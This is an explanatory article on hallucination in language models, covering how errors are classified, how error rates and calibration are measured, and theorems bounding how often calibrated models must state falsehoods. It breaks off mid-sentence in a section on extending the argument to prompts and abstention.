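# Trade-offs between kinds of hallucination in language models, and whether hallucination can be eliminated

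## What counts as a hallucination, and which errors compete with it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their best-known fault is hallucination, which means presenting a plausible but false or unsupported statement as true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude answered with an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it did not know.

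The word "hallucination" came to language research from psychology by way of computer vision. Computer vision researchers first used it in a favourable sense, for a program that filled in the missing detail in a blurred image, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). It later came to mean an error.

### How a model learns to answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a very large body of text through a neural network, usually a transformer, and adjust the network so that it gives high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. The result is a base model, in effect a very good autocomplete. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes by drawing one according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

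OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that training text isn't labeled as true or false, so a model learns only from examples of fluent writing. It learns to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout those examples, but birthdays follow no pattern. Given the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model will probably continue with a date, whether or not the training text contained this researcher's birthday, because dates follow such openings.

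Post-training turns the autocomplete into an assistant. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. Developers first train the base model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of extending it. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative responses and a separate model learns to predict their preferences. Further training pushes the assistant toward responses that the separate model scores highly. Post-training can also teach a model to say "I don't know", but not reliably. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong.

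### The main distinctions

A factuality error contradicts real-world facts, while a faithfulness error contradicts, or lacks support in, the text or instructions the model received. Huang and colleagues illustrate the first with a response that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. Their example of the second is a summary that places the source of the Nile in the "mountain ranges" of central Africa, when the original paragraph places it in the Great Lakes region.

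An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source, or the reverse. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the user supplies a text that dates the founding of Google to 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is the correct year but contradicts the text. Google's search summaries made the opposite error when they recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza. Freethought Blogs' *Two kinds of LLM hallucinations* explains that the summary faithfully reproduced a joke from the forum Reddit.

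Researchers in summarisation and translation have long used another pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a summary says the US approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021, when the article says 2019. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, a summary of an article on COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has already started clinical trials. Such an addition may well be true, and may even help the reader, but it can't be verified from the source.

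Hallucinations can also be divided by whether the model has a source document to work from. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call them closed-domain when it does, as with the Nile summary, and open-domain when it does not, as with PGGB. (Answering from training alone, without search or supplied documents, is usually called "closed-book", so hallucinations in closed-book use are open-domain.) They see no clear statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must occur, since anyone who can check the outputs against the document could filter out the bad ones. Closed-book use provides no document for this check.

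False answers also differ in where they come from. Huang and colleagues describe a model that blamed the building of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no evidence exists. This is fabrication, a specific answer with no knowledge behind it. A model that says Edison invented the light bulb, when in fact he improved on earlier designs, may instead have learned the claim from the many people who repeat it. Kalai and Vempala use an existing term, "imitative falsehoods", for falsehoods that a model copies from its training data.

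Asking again helps to tell the two apart. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, describe fabricated answers as arbitrary and often incompatible from one attempt to the next, which fits the three birthdays. A misconception that the model has learned well should come back the same each time. Detectors that look for disagreement between repeated answers can therefore miss it, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

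### Where the taxonomies disagree

Ji and colleagues define hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness, which they judge against the source. That worked while most systems had a source. Huang and colleagues argued that people now ask chatbots open questions, where most errors are factual, so they made factuality and faithfulness the two main classes. Their faithfulness class is broad enough to include a model that answers a question it should have translated, and a model that correctly reaches 2x = 8 but concludes that x = 3.

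Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that this conflates hallucination with ordinary error. They return to the terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* but redefine *extrinsic* to mean inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. It answers Tokyo, which is consistent with its training data but wrong, because Paris had since hosted the Games. Bang and colleagues class this answer as a factuality failure rather than a hallucination, while Huang and colleagues' scheme counts it as a hallucination because it contradicts a verifiable fact.

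One practical reason for the narrower usage is that the remedies differ. A model that abstains more will hallucinate less without learning anything, whereas new documents can correct outdated knowledge. But the narrower usage is hard to apply, because outsiders rarely see the training data. Bang and colleagues have to assume that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, and they also use questions about things that do not exist. The distinction also doesn't help someone who acts on an outdated answer that matched the training data.

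*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) offers a way to sort out such disagreements. It proposes that anyone calling something a hallucination should first specify a reference world (what counts as true), the inputs visible to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources. By this definition, Huang and colleagues and Bang and colleagues are largely measuring against different reference worlds, and whether the pizza glue answer is a hallucination depends on whether the standard is Reddit or cookery.

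Even with an agreed standard, it can be unclear whether a statement is a hallucination. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, cites a computer-written basketball report in which Marc Gasol scored 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies", and Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts". Both figures are right, but the wording implies that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, when he played for the other team. Reiter would count any statement that leads readers to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. Hallucinations also differ in severity. In notes of a medical consultation, wrongly recording that the patient was vomiting is much worse than wrongly recording that the patient's wife was. A system with more hallucinations in total can therefore be better if fewer of them do harm.

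Definitions also differ on whether a hallucination must be confident. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 lead authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues would reserve the word for wrong answers given without any hedge, and would then rephrase the question to classify the error. If some rewording brings out the correct answer, the model could access the knowledge and the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, they call it a "confabulation". About ten rewordings give fairly stable labels. The test is useful for choosing a remedy, but it reveals little about how the error arose,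 because a misconception that persists through every rewording would get the same label as a pure invention.

### Errors that rise as hallucination falls

The simplest way to reduce the number of false statements a model makes is to have it say less. Much of the difficulty in reducing hallucination comes from the drawbacks of this approach.

One error that competes with hallucination is wrongful abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question it would have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues tested a common remedy for hallucination on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. The model answered each question twice, then abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Their scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for medical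 questions, but it lowers the model's score on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

A model's answer can also fail by omission, when it leaves out something true and relevant, often because including it would risk a mistake. Van Deemter and Reiter's *"Lying" in computer-generated texts* treats omission, like hallucination, as a failing of generated text. A consultation summary that never mentions the patient's vomiting could harm the patient even if every statement in it is true. Counting errors alone does not reveal omissions, so it helps to count true claims as well. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both. The share of incorrect claims was 4.5% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 12.7% for the older o3, but the number of correct claims per response was also lower for GPT-5, at 7.2 against 7.7. GPT-5 might have left out relevant facts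 or only written more concisely, and the counts can't distinguish the two.

Mode collapse is harder to notice, because each answer may be valid on its own. The model loses breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid statements. For example, it might name Fernando Pessoa every time it is asked for a Portuguese poet, even if it is asked a hundred times. The extreme case is a model that memorises an error-free collection of texts and only recites from it. *Why language models hallucinate*, the technical paper that accompanied OpenAI's post of the same name, notes that such a model makes no errors. However, the model also never produces a true sentence that was not already in the collection.

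### Counting correct, wrong and withheld answers

For questions with a single right answer the bookkeeping is simple. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test that grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Write C, W and A for the shares of correct, wrong and abstained responses, so that

C + W + A = 1.

People then report at least three different quantities as the rate of error or hallucination:

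- **W**, the share of all questions that the model gets wrong. OpenAI uses the term "rate of hallucination" for this.
- **W/(C + W)**, the share of *attempted* questions that it gets wrong. Terven and colleagues call this selective risk and report it together with coverage, C + W, the share of questions that the model attempts.
- **W/(W + A)**, the share of questions *not answered correctly* on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, uses this rate, counting partial answers with the abstentions.

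The choice can change which of two models looks better. Suppose two hypothetical models, P and Q, are each asked 100 questions. P knows a lot and rarely declines to answer, while Q knows little and declines most of the questions.

| | Model P | Model Q | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 15 | |
| Wrong | 20 | 10 | |
| Abstained | 20 | 75 | |
| W | 20% | 10% | Q |
| W/(C + W) | 25% | 40% | P |
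| W/(W + A) | 50% | 12% | Q |

Q is less likely than P to give a false answer to a randomly chosen question, but when the models do answer, P's answers are more likely to be true.

Because the three shares add up to one, W/(W + A) equals W/(1 − C), so it also rises when a model learns enough to replace abstentions with correct answers and makes no new mistakes. If P turned 15 of its 20 abstentions into correct answers, its rate would climb from 50% to 80%. The measure is useful for describing what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but it barely reflects how often that happens. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate.

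The three error rates sometimes rank models the same way. In OpenAI's comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini had C = 22%, W = 26% and A = 52%, while the older o4-mini had C = 24%, W = 75% and A = 1%. The newer model does better on all three error rates, although its accuracy, C, is two points lower.

None of these figures measures wrongful abstention directly, because A counts both the questions that the model was right to decline and those it would have answered correctly. Separating them requires a second run in which the model must answer every question. The scheme also has no clear category for hedged answers such as "I would guess", and for long responses that mix true and false claims, evaluators need to count claims instead of answers.

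### Calibration

To abstain well, a model needs some measure of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. Kalai and Vempala credit the notion to Dawid, who explained it in 1982 with a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability.

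Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Calibration is also easier to reach than accuracy. In an example from OpenAI, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

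Calibration does not make a speaker truthful. Suppose a calibrated weather forecaster can't give percentages and must say either "rain" or "dry", choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. On days with a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster wrongly says "rain" with probability 0.3 × 0.7 and wrongly says "dry" with probability 0.7 × 0.3, so 42% of the forecasts are false even though the underlying probabilities are calibrated. A base model writes in much the same way, drawing each continuation in proportion to its probability. Kalai and Vempala's theorem builds on this tension between calibration and truthfulness, using a formal version of calibration that applies to generated facts.

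### Three meanings of "eliminate"

In the strictest sense, eliminating hallucination means making no errors on any possible question (W = 0). Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sets out a theoretical framework in which hallucination is inevitable in any computable language model, regardless of its design or training. Such a claim is true if every model fails on at least one question, so it does not establish how often failures occur or whether they occur on questions that people ask.

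A more modest and clearly achievable aim is to make no errors within a fixed domain, such as the capitals of the world or the contents of one database. OpenAI notes that some models come close to 100% accuracy on simple tests, so they hallucinate almost nothing on them.

Users presumably want W to fall to zero without any loss of correct answers, completeness or breadth. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain, and says in the same list that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no answer that anyone could determine. The two statements are compatible. The ideal model would abstain on exactly the questions it would otherwise get wrong. But the ability to abstain shows only that W can be zero, which a model can achieve by replying "I don't know" to everything, with A = 1 and C = 0.

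## Why a calibrated model must hallucinate on facts it saw once

A base model almost never abstains, because people seldom stop mid-sentence to write that they don't know the rest. Kalai and Vempala, in a theorem presented at the 2024 STOC conference on the theory of computing, put a lower limit on how often a calibrated base model states a falsehood. The limit depends mainly on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. It holds for every training method and network design, even when the data contain no errors.

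### Arbitrary facts and ideal data

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a fact that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but if a program uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences like this one, most of the lunches it describes will be made up. No rule connects Wilkins to tuna, so nobody can work out this fact from other sentences. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, follow from rules that a model can learn from other examples.

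The theorem concerns only statements of the arbitrary kind, true or false, which they call factoids. The conditions are unusually favourable. The source of the documents never changes, the training data are n documents drawn from it independently, and the trained model then writes without a prompt. To represent what a learner can't know in advance, Kalai and Vempala let the source itself vary. In one possible world Wilkins ate tuna, and in another she ate soup. The learner may know how likely each world is, but not which one is real. They then make four assumptions:

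- Each document contains at most one factoid.
- The training documents contain no falsehoods, and every fact has some chance of appearing in a document.
- Falsehoods far outnumber facts. The number of facts is at most e^(−s) times the number of falsehoods, so a larger s means that facts are rarer.
- Given the training data, all the factoids missing from it are equally likely to be true, and each has the same expected probability of appearing in a new document. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.

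Regularity matters most for what follows. Under it, the training data give no hint as to which of the unrecorded lunches took place.

### Calibration as averaging

Kalai and Vempala define calibration over factoids, adding up the probabilities of all the ways to word each one. Calibration over individual words would not be enough for the theorem. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, is calibrated in that sense, but it rarely produces a plausible falsehood because it writes mostly gibberish.

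Let p(y) be the probability that a document from the source states factoid y, and g(y) the probability that a document from the model does. Now sort the factoids into groups and replace each p(y) by the average for its group. The result is a coarsening of p, and a model is calibrated if its own probabilities equal some coarsening. For a factoid y in a group B with |B| members, this means

g(y) = p(B)/|B|.

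A world with only four factoids shows how a calibrated model can err:

| Factoid | Source | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B (true) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| C (true) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| D (false) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

All three models are calibrated. Model 1 copies the source exactly and never errs. Model 2 can't distinguish C from D, so it assigns each the average of their probabilities and states a falsehood 10% of the time. Model 3 can't distinguish any of them and errs 25% of the time. So calibration doesn't cause false statements by itself. The theorem also relies on the fact that no learner can become Model 1, because some facts are missing from the training data.

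Real models are only roughly calibrated. To measure their miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group factoids to which the model gives similar probabilities, average p within each group, and compare the result with g. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between this averaged distribution and g, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of factoids. It ranges from 0 to 1.

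### Estimating the missing mass

How much a learner can't know depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is one the training data did not contain. Nobody can observe this directly, but dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data by n gives an estimate. This estimate is called the singleton rate, or the "monofact" rate in the 2024 paper. OpenAI credits the method to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

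Suppose four of ten documents state fact A, three state fact B, and the remaining three state facts C, D and E, one each. The last three documents each state a fact that none of the other nine contain. An eleventh document should state a new fact about as often, three times in ten, so the estimated missing mass is 30%. For n documents, the estimate is never too low on average, and it is too high by at most 1/n, whatever the distribution of facts. In any one sample the error is usually of the order of 1/√n, which is small for a large corpus.

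### The bound, with an example

In its simplest form, the theorem of Kalai and Vempala is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The hallucination rate here is the probability that the model, writing freely, produces a false factoid. δ is the chosen limit on the chance that the bound fails. The term with s allows mainly for lucky guesses, and the square root for sampling error in Turing's estimate.

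Consider a corpus of n = 1,000,000 documents in which 200,000 facts appear exactly once. Let there be a million falsehoods for every fact, and let δ be 0.01. Then:

- the singleton rate is 200,000/1,000,000 = 0.2
- the allowance for lucky guesses is 3 × 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0003
- the allowance for sampling error is √(6 ln 600/1,000,000), or about 0.0062.

The hallucination rate and the miscalibration must therefore add up to at least 0.1935. A perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 19% of its generations, and a model that hallucinates in only 5% must be miscalibrated by at least 14 percentage points.

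This 19% is a share of unprompted statements of one kind, so it can't be compared with the share of questions a chatbot gets wrong. However, a 2025 paper from OpenAI extends the argument to prompts and to the answer "I don't know".

The bound also depends on each fact having very many false alternatives, so lunches illustrate the theorem better than birthdays, the usual example. A birthday has only 364 false alternatives. With δ = 0.01, the allowance for lucky guesses would be 0.82, which is so large that the bound guarantees no errors. With δ = 0.1, the allowance falls to 0.08, and a calibrated model errs on at least 11% of its birthdays.

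### Why the bound holds

By Turing's estimate, about 20% of the source's further statements would be facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model must assign about the same total probability to unseen statements, because averaging probabilities within a group doesn't change the group's total. Averaging can move probability from an unseen fact to a seen one in the same group, but very little, because unseen statements far outnumber seen ones. Miscalibration can lower the model's total for unseen statements further, but by no more than the amount of miscalibration.

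So the calibrated model puts about 20% of its probability on unseen statements and has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false. By regularity, each is equally likely to be true, and since falsehoods outnumber facts a million to one, that likelihood is at most about one in a million. Whether the model spreads its 20% over billions of lunches or puts it all on one, on average at most about a millionth of that 20% goes to true statements, and the rest is hallucination.

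This argument gives an average over possible worlds. To turn it into a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity with a small average is rarely large. This is why the bound divides e^(−s) by δ.

### A model that almost reaches the limit

A better proof could not raise this lower limit much. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorises the facts in the training data and computes the singleton rate. In the example above, it would state a random memorised fact 80% of the time and a random unseen factoid 20% of the time. Everything it has memorised is true, so it hallucinates at most 20% of the time. With 99% probability, its miscalibration is also below 0.8 percentage points. So no general theorem could show that well-calibrated models must hallucinate in more than 20% of generations here, and the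 existing theorem already gives a lower limit of 19%.

They admit that the algorithm is neither efficient nor a good language model. It ignores how often each fact appeared, and it makes up one statement in five. But it shows that calibration is a weak condition, since a program that has learned only a list of facts and one number can meet it.

### Whether base models are calibrated

The theorem would matter little in practice if pretraining did not produce calibrated models. Developers train base models to minimise log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that comes next. A low loss does not by itself force a model to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6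 bits, per document, which is small compared with the total loss for a long document.

But training would not normally leave a model in this state, because the model could easily be improved by making it write "yay" less often. OpenAI makes a general version of this argument. If the total probability a model gives to all statements above some threshold is higher or lower than their total probability in the source, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, so training hasn't yet reached a minimum. This shows why pretraining naturally produces calibration at one threshold, which is a weaker property than the one in the 2024 theorem.

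In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are calibrated when they answer questions. They put questions from four datasets to models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and sampled many answers to each question. Another model reduced each answer to its meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They measured a model's confidence as the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Base models that replied with a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, meaning that when they were 70% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. Models trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

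These results make the theorem's premise plausible for base models, but they don't establish it. Nakkiran and colleagues measured whether a model's most probable answer to a question is correct, whereas the theorem concerns the probabilities of whole, unprompted statements. Kalai and Vempala concede that their version of calibration is computationally intractable to measure for many models.

### Facts outside the theorem

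Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. It applies to models that remain calibrated, and developers change models after pretraining. For example, GPT-4 became less calibrated on a multiple-choice test after OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to it. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as the trade-off their theorem would suggest, in which post-training reduces hallucination but makes the model less calibrated.

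The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules, and little reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times. References to books and articles are among these facts, because authors and institutions advertise their publications. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet early chatbots were notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest another cause, such as a network too small to store all the titles along with everything else. If so, better models could avoid inventing references without further training to suppress the fault, and invented references have indeed become rarer.

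Because singleton rates differ so much between kinds of fact, the bound is most useful when applied to each kind separately. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunch might be singletons, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it describes. Much of the web can plausibly appear only once in training data, because developers deliberately remove duplicates and because documents such as the minutes of public meetings contain many details that nobody repeats. In many collections that follow a power law, with a few very common items and many rare ones, the share of items that appear once stays about the same as the collection grows.

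Real data also differ from the ideal conditions. Errors in the training text and misleading prompts would probably increase hallucination, but Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that other differences could reduce it, for instance if models make fewer errors on documents that contain several facts.

### Tests with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on how singletons, miscalibration and hallucination are related. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact was a row from the film database IMDb, giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the singleton rate by repeating some rows more often than others. Each model trained on 10,000 rows and then generated 10,000, and any generated row that was not in the full set of true rows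 counted as a hallucination.

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. A 50% hallucination rate at a 100% singleton rate is consistent with the theorem if these models were badly miscalibrated, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate.

They then deliberately made models miscalibrated without changing the singleton rate. When they gave extra weight to 312 training rows, about 6% of the data, hallucination fell by half in some cases. The models became overconfident about those rows and produced unseen combinations less often.

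For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models learned faster and hallucinated less when fewer biographies were singletons. In one run, with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. The hallucination rate of T5-small, the smallest model, dropped by about 40%.

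However, the model's accuracy when asked to complete a given person's details stayed about the same after the intervention. Without the intervention, accuracy kept improving slowly, but hallucination stayed high. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may become more likely to mention the repeated facts when it writes freely, which would reduce its breadth.

The timing of the repetition also mattered, which the theorem does not predict. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models, which improved by 8–10% when the repetition came early. Repeating at both stages helped none of the four models. The theorem gives a lower limit, so a model with few singletons or a lot of miscalibration can hallucinate less but doesn't have to. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation between the three quantities varied with the kind of model, and they used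 the bound as a guide to what to try rather than as a formula. All four transformers are far smaller than current chatbots, and the experiments cover fine-tuning on uniform biographies, not pretraining on the web.

### Giving up calibration is not enough

If calibration forces errors, a developer might hope to avoid them by making the model miscalibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this works only if the model also stops making new statements. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability at all to statements outside its training data. Keep the assumptions that falsehoods far outnumber facts and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Then a model that innovates also hallucinates, with probability at least

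1 − K/|U|,

where K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the number of statements that the data did not contain.

The proof starts with any unseen statement that the model might produce. There are at most K facts among the |U| unseen statements, and all are equally likely to be true, so the chance that this one is true is at most K/|U|. Otherwise it is false, and the model has a positive probability of stating it. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contain only facts and every falsehood is therefore new. The proof doesn't use calibration, which matters only because a calibrated model has to innovate whenever the missing mass is above zero.

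Taken alone, this result is weak. Language models commonly give every possible string some tiny probability, so they all hallucinate in this sense, and Kalai and Vempala had already noted that the important question is how often. Das and Srivastava therefore also bound the rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|)),

where the innovation rate is the total probability that the model gives to new statements. With a million falsehoods per fact and δ = 0.01, at least 99.99% of that probability falls on falsehoods. The model in the earlier example that erred on 5% of its generations can't have been making many true discoveries as well. It must have reduced its new statements to about 5% of its output.

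Another bound holds with higher confidence but guarantees only a much lower rate of hallucination. Its proof covers the two ways a model might avoid hallucinating. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of that probability falls on falsehoods because there are so few facts, and if it concentrates on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false because nothing distinguishes the facts from the falsehoods.

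More data alone does not eliminate hallucination either. One version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem dropped the assumption about how probable unseen statements are in new documents, but its error term grew with the size of the corpus. A bound on a probability is useless once the error term reaches 1, and in the million-document example the term would be 300. This left open whether a large enough corpus could end hallucination. In Das and Srivastava's result, the false share of new statements does not depend on the size of the corpus.

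A larger corpus can still reduce the missing mass, and a calibrated model then needs to make fewer new statements. Das and Srivastava also convert their result into a bound based on the missing mass, but this requires dividing by K + 1. The million-document corpus contains at least 200,000 different facts, so the minimum hallucination rate this bound guarantees is at most about one in a million, which is above zero but too small to matter in practice.

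Das and Srivastava repeated the biography test with simple models that predict each word from the few before it. Every new statement was false, so the innovation and hallucination rates were identical. They then trained similar models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked a person and four language models whether each output could be a review. Innovation and hallucination again rose and fell together. But the review test mostly measures whether a text makes sense, not whether it is true, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relation holds for modern language models.

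### When some unseen statements are likelier than others

Both theorems assume regularity, but real facts are seldom perfectly regular, and even the invented lunches are not. If the data record that Wilkins had tuna on Tuesday, he can't have had any other lunch that day, so the unseen statements that remain possible are more likely to be true than the average unseen statement. Kalai and Vempala therefore relax the assumption, requiring only that no unseen statement be more than r times as likely as the average one to be true, or to appear in a new document. If a fifth of all lunches are unrecorded, r is about 5.

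The drawback is that the allowance for lucky guesses is multiplied by r. In the million-document example, r = 100 lowers the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model from 19% to 16%, and the guarantee disappears at about r = 650. Das and Srivastava's bound disappears at r = 10,000.

A calibrated model would still hallucinate at that point. Averaged over possible worlds, it would err on nearly 20% of its generations, but the step from that average to a 99% guarantee fails. Even a statement 650 times as likely to be true as a one-in-a-million chance is false with odds of about 1,500 to 1. Moderate irregularity therefore weakens the theorems but barely helps the model. To avoid errors while still making new statements, it needs candidates that are probably true.

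Kalai and Vempala accept that such candidates exist. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns their habits will invent less. Science has many more. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under strict regularity scientific discovery would be practically impossible for any learning method, because no unseen truth would stand out from the falsehoods. They replace the assumption with a "frontier", a set of unseen statements that each have a probability between α and β of being true. Everything else unseen remains as hopeless as before. For statements on the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations must lie between

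α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model makes one discovery per hallucination on average. If the best candidates are 90% likely to be true, it can average at most nine discoveries per hallucination. A calibrated model that put its whole 20% on candidates with a 50% chance would hallucinate at a rate of about 10%, half of what strict regularity implies. About another 10% of its output would be new and true, which the original theorem almost rules out.

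In this setting, singletons also go with more discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models of 20 and 12 billion parameters to propose new materials, and varied how many training examples had a combination of chemical elements that appeared only once. They tested the models on materials added to a public database after the training data ended. The more singletons in the training set, the more of these materials the models identified exactly. The same happened with edits to DNA sequences. When the test materials came from the same version of the database as the training data, hallucinations increased along with discoveries.

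Calibration, the theorem's other ingredient, also mattered. In models trained three or five times on the same examples, calibration worsened as singletons increased, and the extra singletons brought no extra discoveries. The match with the theory is loose, however, because the models answered prompts and what appeared once was a combination of elements, not a fact. Uzunoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so nobody can yet use the ratio to forecast how many errors will accompany a discovery.

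With enough structure, errors can in principle be made arbitrarily rare. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) studies learning without assuming calibration or regularity. In one of its constructions, a learner must choose between two models, one always truthful and the other always wrong. The training data are entirely true, but they include isolated facts that look like the wrong model's output. For any amount of training data, there are worlds in which the learner picks the wrong model more than a third of the time.

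Wu and colleagues prove, however, that a learner can go beyond its training data and keep its hallucination rate as low as desired if it knows in advance that the facts follow a rule from a family with finite VC dimension. Finite VC dimension limits how many different patterns of true and false the family's rules can produce. The learner also needs enough examples and freedom in the form of its model. Truthful data alone can't supply knowledge of the family, so it has to come from the design of the learner or from other information about what is true.

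Mathematics has this kind of structure. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that while they were working on their paper, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The result was new, but it followed from rules, and others could check it. Das and Srivastava likewise suggest that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate. A model has neither rules nor feedback to help it work out what a stranger ate for an unrecorded lunch, so it can avoid inventing an answer only by not naming a lunch.

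## Extending the argument to prompts and to models that can say "I don't know"

The 2024 theorem assumes a model that writes without a prompt and never abstains, but people ask chatbots questions, and a chatbot can reply that it doesn't know. In September 2025 a preprint from OpenAI added prompts and abstention to the argument, and in April 2026 Kalai and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature*. They compare writing a statement with judging whether a finished statement is valid, which is in some sense easier.

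OpenAI illustrates such judgements with photographs of pets. Given millions of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to tell the animals apart. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, even the most advanced algorithm would make mistakes, because birthdays are essentially random. Researchers have studied such classification errors for decades, and the new argument applies their findings to language models.

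### Using a language model as a classifier

The plausible texts that a model might write fall into two sets, the valid texts V and the errors E. As in the 2024 theorem, the training text contains no errors. The source produces text x with probability p(x), and the model produces it with probability g(x).

Suppose an examiner tosses a coin. On heads, the examiner shows a text drawn from the source, so the text is valid. On tails, the examiner shows an error picked from E, with every error equally likely. The "is it valid" problem is to tell whether the text shown is valid or an error.

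Any language model can attempt this test. It accepts a text as valid if g(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model wrote nothing but errors and chose among them evenly. Kalai and colleagues prove that

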